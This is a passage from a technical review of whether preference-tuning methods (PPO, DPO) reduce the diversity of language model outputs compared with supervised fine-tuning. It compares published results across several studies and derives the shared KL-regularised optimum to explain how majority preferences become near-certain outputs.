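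PPO may have scored well on the other sets because of its training settings. Janiak and colleagues tuned the penalty to keep PPO's KL divergence from the reference below 6, because the model refused many more harmless requests above that level. A PPO model that stays this close to its starting point may not have had the chance to lose much diversity. The gaps between methods are also small. The largest on any Sentence-BERT row is 0.041, while raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 moved the SFT model's score on AlpacaFarm from 0.069 to 0.258. The paper gives bootstrap confidence intervals for win rates but not for diversity, so we can't tell which of the smaller gaps would appear again in a second run.

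In a third comparison, PPO looks very good or very bad depending on the data used to train the SFT model. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and measured the diversity of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They tried four ways of preparing the model for the change of domain. The first used only Reddit data. Two others used news articles in the supervised stage, either alone or mixed with Reddit posts. The last, pseudolabelling, used machine-made labels in the new domain instead of human ones.

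| Preparation | Semantic: SFT | Semantic: PPO | Semantic: DPO | Syntactic: SFT | Syntactic: PPO | Syntactic: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Supervised training on news | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Supervised training on both | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pseudolabelling | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

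PPO has less than half the semantic diversity of SFT with Reddit data alone, but three times as much with pseudolabels. PPO's own score hardly differs between those two rows (0.21 and 0.22), whereas the SFT score falls from 0.46 to 0.07, so nearly all of the reversal comes from the SFT model. Claims that a preference method "reduces diversity" are always relative to a baseline, which can itself be unusually varied or unusually narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, models were sometimes more diverse than the target texts and sometimes less, depending on model and dataset, and further supervised training moved them closer to the target in both cases.

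The high score of 0.46 might also be less desirable than it looks, because the scores aren't filtered for quality and so can't separate useful variety from error. News is outside the domain of a model trained only on Reddit posts, and poor summaries can differ from each other in many ways.

### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

The evidence that DPO reduces variety of meaning relative to SFT is more consistent. In the table of LLaMA-7B results, DPO's Sentence-BERT score is 2% to 11% lower than SFT's on all four test sets. In Karouzos and colleagues' summaries, DPO is far below SFT with Reddit data alone, about a third below it after mixed supervised training, and level with it in the other two settings.

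Shypula and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from programs and stories. They drew on published models in the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 families, each of which has an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint at two sizes. They ran every model with three prompt formats: one with no examples, one with two worked examples, and one with two examples and written reasoning. This gives twelve matched SFT–DPO pairs. They reported differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two means divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

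$$d = \frac{\bar{D}_2 - \bar{D}_1}{s}$$

where $\bar{D}_1$ and $\bar{D}_2$ are the average diversity scores of the two groups of models and $s$ is their standard deviation. By convention an absolute value above 0.8 is large. A large $d$ means that the gap is wide compared with the variation among models and prompt formats. It does not mean that the models lost a large fraction of their diversity.

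| Comparison | Words | Syntax trees | Embedding or judged diversity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs: DPO minus SFT | −0.63 | −0.90 | −1.52 | 0.39 (not significant) |
| Programs: RL minus SFT | −1.20 | −2.43 | −2.29 | 2.49 |
| Programs: RL minus DPO | −0.78 | −0.60 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Stories: DPO minus SFT | 1.12 | – | −1.61 | 0.96 |
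| Stories: RL minus SFT | 3.60 | – | −4.67 | 2.76 |
| Stories: RL minus DPO | 0.28 (not significant) | – | −0.40 | 0.59 |

"RL" stands for reinforcement learning. The fourth column uses embeddings for programs and a gpt-4.1-mini judge for stories, and neither takes quality into account.

On programs, DPO lowered diversity of wording, structure and embeddings. When Shypula and colleagues kept only valid programs, the embedding gap between DPO and SFT shrank from −1.52 to −0.89. Preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than SFT models, but this lead depends heavily on the RL models. DPO's own advantage over SFT was 0.39 (p = 0.266), which could easily be due to chance.

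In story writing, DPO models used a wider range of words than SFT models, but the judge rated the DPO stories as more alike in concept and theme. Whether DPO appears to help therefore depends on whether one counts distinct phrases or looks for new plots.

The raw story scores in the paper's appendix also show how uneven the effect was. Each figure below is a model's average across the three prompt formats.

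| Model family and size | Judged diversity: SFT | Judged diversity: DPO | Change | Effective semantic diversity: SFT | Effective semantic diversity: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 7B | 68.1 | 60.6 | −11% | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| Tülu 2, 70B | 52.6 | 46.8 | −11% | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 58.6 | 31.6 | −46% | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | −50% | 19.4 | 18.5 |

DPO removed about a tenth of the judged diversity in Tülu 2 and about half in Tülu 3, a more than fourfold difference. Model size made little difference within either family. The base model, supervised data, preference pairs and training settings all changed between the two recipes, so we can't tell from the scores which change was responsible. The average quality score also rose more in the smaller Tülu 3 model (from 57 to 88) than in the smaller Tülu 2 model (from 52 to 62). This would be consistent with the Tülu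 3 training moving its models further from their starting point, which improved quality more but also removed more diversity.

The last two columns conflict with the published result. Effective semantic diversity averages 16.9 across both the twelve SFT configurations and the twelve DPO configurations, with DPO higher in six pairs and lower in six. The paper reports a $d$ of 0.96 with a p-value of 0.001, which cannot come from those scores. The RL models average 18.7, against 19.4 for the SFT models of the same family and size, yet the reported $d$ is 2.76 in favour of RL. Perhaps the tests and the appendix used different runs. Until someone reconciles them, the safer conclusion about stories is that DPO's gain in quality roughly cancelled its loss of diversity on this metric. This is still more favourable to DPO than the judged diversity alone, but much less favourable than the published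 claim.

In *Mind the Gap*, another study of stories, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models wrote less diverse narratives than their base models, and that most of the loss came from the DPO stage. They proposed conformative decoding, which runs the base model alongside the tuned one during sampling to restore some of the variety. It typically did so without lowering quality, which suggests that the missing variety was not all bad writing.

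Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied incipits, or opening words, so that base and tuned models would do the same task, because base models do not reliably follow a request for a story. The 50 samples for each writing prompt therefore did not all start from an identical input, which makes the measurement slightly different from sampling one prompt repeatedly. Variety in the openings adds to every model's diversity score and may make the gaps between models look smaller. The study did not include human ratings of diversity, because judging a set of stories requires so much reading that participants tire.

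The finding does not generalise to every model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, earlier research found that some model lineages lose the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO. *Mind the Gap* did not include PPO in its comparison, so a steep drop in diversity at DPO does not show that PPO would have reduced diversity less at the same point.

### DPO against PPO

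The RL models in Shypula and colleagues' study do not provide the missing PPO comparison, because they are Tülu 3 models that had already gone through DPO. Their reinforcement learning stage also used verifiable rewards, whereas classic RLHF uses a reward model trained on human preferences.

The comparison also rests on few independent models. Only three RL models have an SFT or DPO counterpart from the same family: an 8B model trained with PPO, an 8B model trained with GRPO, and a 70B model trained with PPO. With three prompt formats, they form nine pairs. The p-value of 0.004 that recurs in the RL results is the smallest the test can produce with nine pairs, and it appears when all nine differ in the same direction. But the three pairs from each model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with nine independent pairs.

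In this comparison, adding PPO with verifiable rewards after DPO reduced variety of meaning only slightly further. On stories, the 8B model's judged diversity fell from 58.6 after SFT to 31.6 after DPO and 28.2 after PPO. The 70B model's fell from 55.1 to 27.4 to 26.0 over the same stages. On programs, the PPO stage reduced the variety of words and syntax trees but left embedding diversity unchanged.

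The study includes Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, which were trained with PPO and share base models with Tülu 2. On stories, the 7B Chat model scored higher than the 7B Tülu 2 DPO model on judged diversity (68.0 against 60.6), but much lower on average quality (19 against 62) and effective semantic diversity (3.4 against 13.4). Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's preference-tuned ones because the two pipelines differ in their supervised data and much else.

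The LLaMA-7B experiments compare PPO and DPO more fairly, because both methods start from the same checkpoint and use the same preference data. The result depends on the measure. PPO has the higher NLI score on all four test sets. Its Sentence-BERT score is also higher on the three instruction sets, but DPO's is higher on Reddit summaries (0.362 versus 0.340). DPO has the higher EAD on every set.

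Differences between the runs complicate even this comparison. Janiak and colleagues used $\beta = 0.4$ for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and set PPO's learning rate to ten times DPO's. They limited PPO's divergence from the reference model but reported no corresponding figure for DPO. If the DPO model diverged further, that might explain its lower Sentence-BERT scores, rather than anything particular to the method. A plot of diversity against KL divergence for each method would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

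DPO tended to produce long answers, and a Llama-3.1-70B judge rated them less concise than the reference answer on 57% of AlpacaFarm prompts, compared with 38% for PPO. The judge rated PPO's answers factually worse than the reference more often than DPO's on both AlpacaEval (41% against 34%) and Sequential Instructions (25% against 15%), so some of PPO's extra diversity on those sets may consist of extra mistakes. But on AlpacaFarm, PPO had slightly fewer factual failures than DPO and still had a higher Sentence-BERT diversity score, so mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

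PPO had a modest advantage over DPO in the diversity of news summaries. With Reddit data alone, DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity (0.24 vs. 0.21) and clearly more syntactic diversity (0.75 vs. 0.63), but PPO kept more logical diversity (1.07 vs. 0.95). PPO scored higher on all three measures after mixed supervised training and after pseudolabelling. After supervised training on news, the two were nearly equal.

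Pseudolabelling produced the widest gap. DPO ended with the same semantic diversity score as SFT, 0.07, and KTO and ORPO were within 0.01 of it. PPO reached 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, while DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline, which may explain the difference, but one experiment with one model can't establish that. The scores didn't divide the same way in the Reddit-only setting. There GRPO kept a semantic diversity of 0.35 and PPO only 0.21, although both are on-policy, and KTO, which is offline, kept 0.41.

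### Where DPO ranks first

In the LLaMA-7B experiments, DPO has the highest EAD of the three methods on all four test sets, with no quality filter. This is an exception to the pattern in the other results, but the lead over the runner-up is small, ranging from 0.002 on Reddit summaries to 0.013 on AlpacaEval. DPO also has the lowest Sentence-BERT score of the three on every instruction-following set, which suggests that the DPO model phrased similar content in more ways. Its longer answers might also have raised its EAD, which only partly corrects for length.

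It is unclear whether the lead holds at low temperature. In the component scores for temperature 0.1, PPO has the higher EAD on all four sets. But those PPO scores don't match the averages the paper reports for the same model at that temperature. For three of the four sets, the averages would imply lower EAD values than the component scores show.

The averages have a further fault that matters to anyone who reads only the summary charts. Janiak and colleagues describe their overall diversity score as the mean of Sentence-BERT, NLI and EAD. At temperature 1, nearly all of the published values for SFT, PPO and DPO on the instruction sets equal the mean of Sentence-BERT and EAD alone. On Reddit summaries, the published value is one minus that mean. The inversion changes the order of the methods:

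| Reddit summaries, temperature 1 | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diversity as published | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.394 |
| Mean of Sentence-BERT and EAD | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Mean of all three measures | 0.696 | 0.680 | 0.695 |

PPO appears the most diverse in the published row and the least diverse in the other two. When all three measures are weighted equally, PPO ranks first on the instruction sets and last on summaries, and the top and bottom methods never differ by more than 0.02. Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are similar in overall diversity still holds after the correction. They suggest that the gaps are small because they trained their model only on instruction-following data. Averaging different measures also tends to hide such gaps, since DPO's gains on one measure offset its losses on another.

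Janiak and colleagues repeated part of their work with a second model, Qwen2, but did not train a PPO version of it or report diversity scores, so they did not test whether the LLaMA-7B ranking holds for another model.

### Rankings by study and measure

In the table, ">" means "more diverse than". "DPO + RL" marks models that went through DPO and then reinforcement learning.

| Study | Starting point | Measure | Ranking |
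|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT models for summarisation | Wording and meaning | SFT > PPO; no DPO model |
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT models for general instructions | Wording and meaning | No meaningful difference between SFT and PPO; no DPO model |
| Shypula and colleagues | Tülu SFT models, programs | Embedding diversity | SFT > DPO; DPO + RL level with DPO |
| Shypula and colleagues | Tülu SFT models, programs | Effective semantic diversity | DPO + RL > SFT; DPO not clearly different from either |
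| Shypula and colleagues | Tülu SFT models, stories | Judged diversity before quality | SFT > DPO > DPO + RL |
| Shypula and colleagues | Tülu SFT models, stories | Effective semantic diversity | DPO + RL > DPO > SFT in the published tests; SFT level with DPO in the raw scores |
| Janiak and colleagues | One LLaMA-7B SFT model | Sentence-BERT | PPO > SFT > DPO on two sets; SFT > PPO > DPO on one; SFT > DPO > PPO on summaries |
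| Janiak and colleagues | One LLaMA-7B SFT model | NLI | PPO first on all four sets |
| Janiak and colleagues | One LLaMA-7B SFT model | EAD | DPO first on all four sets |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit data only | Semantic diversity of news summaries | SFT > DPO > PPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training on news | Semantic diversity of news summaries | All three within 0.01 |
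| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training on both domains | Semantic diversity of news summaries | SFT > PPO > DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, pseudolabelling | Semantic diversity of news summaries | PPO > SFT and DPO, which tie |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Base models and their instruction-tuned versions | Diversity of stories | Largest loss at DPO; no PPO comparison |

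## What the objective shared by PPO and DPO predicts

In theory, PPO and DPO should produce equally diverse answers when they use the same preferences, reference model and penalty, because their objectives have the same optimal distribution over answers. This prediction assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no real training run has, and published comparisons disagree about which method keeps answers more varied. The optimal distribution can be very narrow, so a model can lose most of its variety even when training works exactly as intended.

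### One target for both methods

For a single prompt, the objective that PPO climbs is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives

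$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, in which each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

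DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. The unknown $Z$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards:

$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference. Substituting the right-hand side into that model, with the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss. With unlimited labels for a pair, the loss is lowest when the trainable model's implied preference equals the true share of people who prefer each answer. If the pairs link every possible answer to every other, only $\pi^*$ meets this condition for every pair.

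The two methods share a target only if several other assumptions hold. People's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, PPO's reward model must have learned them exactly, and the network must be able to represent $\pi^*$. The coefficient $\beta$ must also apply to the same reward scale in both runs. In the formula, $r$ and $\beta$ appear only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In DPO, how often people prefer one response to another fixes the scale of the reward. If the PPO code rescales the reward model's scores, PPO has a different target from DPO, even if both runs set $\beta = 0.1$.

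### How an 80% preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, about 1.39. The odds of the first answer under the target are then $e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds of the preferred answer | Its probability | Chance that two samples differ |
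|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0002% |

At $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the split in opinion, and at any smaller value it exaggerates the majority. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Dividing that gap by $\beta$ raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ squares the model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second.

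Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this 80/20 example and prove that, in general, if a share $p$ of people prefer an answer $y$, its probability under the optimum shared by PPO and DPO is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 in both RLHF and DPO, so $p$ is raised to a power between 10 and 100.

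With more than two answers, $p$ becomes the share of people who like a given answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four policies receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the reference model gives the four equal probability, the target at $\beta = 0.5$ gives them probabilities of about 81%, 11%, 6% and 3%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the leading policy gets 99.996%, although 45% of people prefer another policy.

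Whether this is harmful depends on why people disagreed. A reward gap of $\ln 4$ can mean that 80% of people firmly prefer the first answer and 20% firmly prefer the second. It can also mean that everyone slightly prefers the first answer but picks the second by mistake 20% of the time. The formula exaggerates the majority equally in both cases, but in the second case this removes errors, much as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise.

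They also argue that the same process eliminates harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms. Whether it does depends on how even the preference is. A 51% preference for one word becomes 60% at $\beta = 0.1$, which leaves plenty of variety, but 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. If people are split exactly evenly, the reward gap is zero and the reference model's ratio stays the same at any $\beta$.

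*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This seems to contradict the argument above. The proof is correct, but it counts only a probability of zero as collapse, which is too strict a definition to help a user. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the example above, the less popular answer still has a positive probability, but someone would need about a million samples on average to see it once.

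### Preference collapse and the reference model

A small $\beta$ can cause a minority view to be lost. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how this can also happen at $\beta = 1$ with a perfect reward model. The target multiplies the preference odds by the reference model's odds, so any imbalance in the reference model carries over. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences.

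In the next example, the reference model gives answer A 95% and answer B 5%, but 80% of people prefer B.

| $\beta$ | Probability of B | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 0.004% |

At $\beta = 1$ the model is still more likely to give the answer that most people reject, which is the bias that concerns Xiao and colleagues. But diversity has tripled, and it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls until the preferences cancel the reference model's imbalance. Once $\beta$ is small enough for the reward to dominate, diversity falls again. Preference tuning can therefore make a model more varied than its SFT checkpoint when that checkpoint is narrow and people like the answers it rarely gives.

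Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta. They generated two responses to each prompt and calculated how the reference model divided probability between them. One response usually received nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because every additional token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below one. An uneven split therefore doesn't necessarily mean low output diversity. A model can spread its probability over millions of stories, and two of them may still differ in probability by a factor of a thousand because one is a paragraph longer.

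Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the model maximises the average of $r(y) - \log\pi(y)$. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which matches the preferences and has no reference term. In practice, this made the text incoherent. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and without a reference model, only the reward model keeps their probability low.

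Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They trained models with PPO on both this objective and standard RLHF, then measured the KL divergence between each trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. The divergence was lower with the new objective, at 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Yet output entropy was also lower than under standard RLHF in all 18 settings they report. The entropy values, mostly between 0.5 and 2, are small enough that they are probably averages per token. Responses were also about twice as long with the new objective, so entropy per response may not have fallen. Either way, matching people's preferences between two given answers doesn't guarantee varied output.

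The same experiments give a rough test of whether a larger $\beta$ preserves variety. Under standard RLHF, Llama-2-7B's entropy rose from 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1.05 at $\beta = 1$, as the formula suggests, while OPT-1.3B's hardly changed (1.85 and 1.84). Kirk and colleagues found the opposite effect, with a higher KL coefficient making PPO's summaries less varied. This can't happen at the optimum with only two answers, because once training has made the model less diverse than its reference, a larger $\beta$ can only restore diversity. Their result must come from the more complicated set of answers a real model can give, or from training that stopped short of the optimum.

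### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but stop using one coefficient for both parts of the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the cross-entropy term that ties the model to its reference. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

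The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers the ordinary objective. In the 80/20 example with an even reference, $\alpha$ alone determines the odds, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces them from a million to one to 1,024 to one, and $\alpha = 1$ restores 4 to 1. A DPO-style loss reaches the same optimum without reinforcement learning:

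$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The optimum also equals the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. This resembles sampling at a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$, but it acts on whole answers rather than one token at a time. Ordinary temperature makes every token riskier, and one bad token can ruin the rest of the answer. The DPO model kept naming its doctor Amelia when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At a token temperature of 1.4, it produced new names, but also fragments of code and invented words. Soft Preference Learning at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ varied the characters with much less damage to the language.

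To measure this more widely, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ and ratios $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three diversity measures against three quality measures. In all nine plots, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with higher token temperatures. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that discard unlikely tokens. Raising $\alpha$ too far reduced quality, so full proportional representation at $\alpha = 1$ was not the best practical setting.

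When only one of many attempts had to succeed, their method outperformed ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems by 10% at 128 attempts, and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems because it concentrates on the most likely approach, which usually works for them.

These results are good evidence that the weight on entropy affects diversity in DPO. Diversity is lost because the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty is too small relative to the reward. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty itself, which is confusing because removing the penalty would leave even less diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the reward instead, by dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. Common outcomes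 then get less reward, and preventing collapse no longer depends on the KL term.

### Does reverse KL cause the collapse?

A popular explanation is that RLHF narrows models because its penalty uses reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. If so, a different divergence should help. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, tested this by generalising DPO. They considered penalties of the form $D_f = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))]$, where $f$ is a convex function, and showed that for many choices of $f$ the reward is

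$$r(y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The constant cancels when two answers are compared, as $\beta\log Z$ did before, so the preference pairs are again enough for training. Reverse KL has $f'(u) = \log u + 1$ and gives ordinary DPO. Forward KL has $f'(u) = -1/u$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two.

They fine-tuned the language model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's preference data and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the responses overlaps, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

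| Penalty | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The most diverse model, trained with forward KL, is also the least accurate, which weakens the apparent support for the popular explanation. Accuracy for DPO usually means how often a model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. If it does here, guessing would score 50% and the forward-KL model had learned very little, which could explain its diversity. The Jensen–Shannon model gives the fairest comparison with ordinary DPO, because it is almost equally accurate, and it is only slightly more diverse. All three diversity measures are based on wording or token probabilities, so they can't show whether the responses contained different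 ideas.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reject the explanation itself. They treat language models as flexible enough to match a target with many peaks whichever divergence training minimises. What matters, they argue, is whether the target has many peaks to begin with. For the usual reverse-KL penalty, the answer follows from the ratio of two probabilities:

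$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by only 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the one with the higher reward becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference, so lowering $\beta$ never makes a correct but unusual answer more likely relative to a correct and common one. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which of the two is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where a common output earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1. According to the formula, the rarer output should become the more likely one when $\beta$ falls below about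 0.132, and in the trained model the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

They also derive the optimum for a forward-KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This optimum can also concentrate on one answer when $\beta$ is small. In the 80/20 example it gives odds of about 28 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 277 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. Forward KL is therefore far more diverse than reverse KL at $\beta = 0.1$, where reverse KL gives odds of a million to one. But reverse KL also gives 28 to 1 if $\beta$ is about 0.42. With two answers, changing $\beta$ can achieve anything that changing the divergence can. If Wang and colleagues used one value of $\beta$ for all the models in the table, the forward-KL model was under a stronger restraint, which would explain both its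 low accuracy and its diversity. Separating the effect of the divergence from the effect of the restraint's strength would require varying $\beta$ for each divergence and comparing models of equal accuracy.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account on language models with on-policy reinforcement learning, not DPO. In the simplest test, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Their formula predicts less collapse than this, because equal rewards should preserve the base model's ratio. A run that ends with only 2s has therefore moved away from the optimum. Training may have amplified chance differences in the early samples. If so, on-policy training can narrow a model's output even when the objective does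 not require it.

Their remedy raises the reward of good but unlikely answers until the target gives every answer above a quality threshold the same probability. In the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The benefit was less clear on open-ended chat prompts. With Qwen3-1.7B, the forward-KL version averaged 4.62 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model, with standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding diversity was 0.193 for both the forward-KL version and GRPO, down from 0.220 before training.

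### What follows for DPO against PPO

The mode-seeking explanation gives no simple reason to expect DPO to be more diverse than PPO, since both methods derive from the same reverse-KL objective. A difference could arise if the network can't represent the target $\pi^*$. PPO minimises reverse KL to $\pi^*$, so it might then miss some of its peaks, while DPO's loss on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee that peaks will be either kept or lost.

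Wang and colleagues compared the two methods directly on efficiency and quality, but not on diversity. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference, even though PPO had access to the true reward. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, the DPO variants matched or beat their PPO counterparts. The optimum shared by both methods has the highest reward possible at its divergence from the reference, so PPO's lower reward means that PPO had not reached it. This does not show which method's answers were more varied.

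The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, concludes that the objective causes collapse regardless of which algorithm optimises it. If so, DPO and PPO should differ only when their reference models, reward scales or values of $\beta$ differ. These settings often do differ. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, for example, $\beta$ was 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. If PPO's rewards kept the Bradley–Terry scale, an 80% preference would become odds of 32 to 1 under PPO's target and about a million to one under DPO's. This is consistent with DPO's lower embedding diversity on the three instruction sets, but not with its higher score on Reddit summaries.

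The size of the effect fits the prediction much less well. Their DPO model kept at least 89% of the SFT model's embedding diversity on every test set. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that only 30–40% of their DPO model's 128 solutions to a maths problem were repeats. Many answers may have nearly equal rewards, which would let variety survive at a small $\beta$. Real training also probably stops well before the optimum, in which case the formula gives the direction of the change but not its size.

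Another result is harder to reconcile with a shared target. After pseudolabelling, Karouzos and colleagues' PPO model was far more varied than its SFT baseline, but their DPO model was not. The 95/5 example shows how preference tuning can raise diversity above a narrow starting point, but at matched settings DPO should raise it too. The formula also has no term for how varied the preference pairs are. With unlimited data, the pairs affect the optimum only through the preferences they record, so the preference-data hypothesis can be true only if the effect comes from the limits of a finite dataset or of the training itself.

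## How learning from fixed pairs differs from learning from the model's own samples

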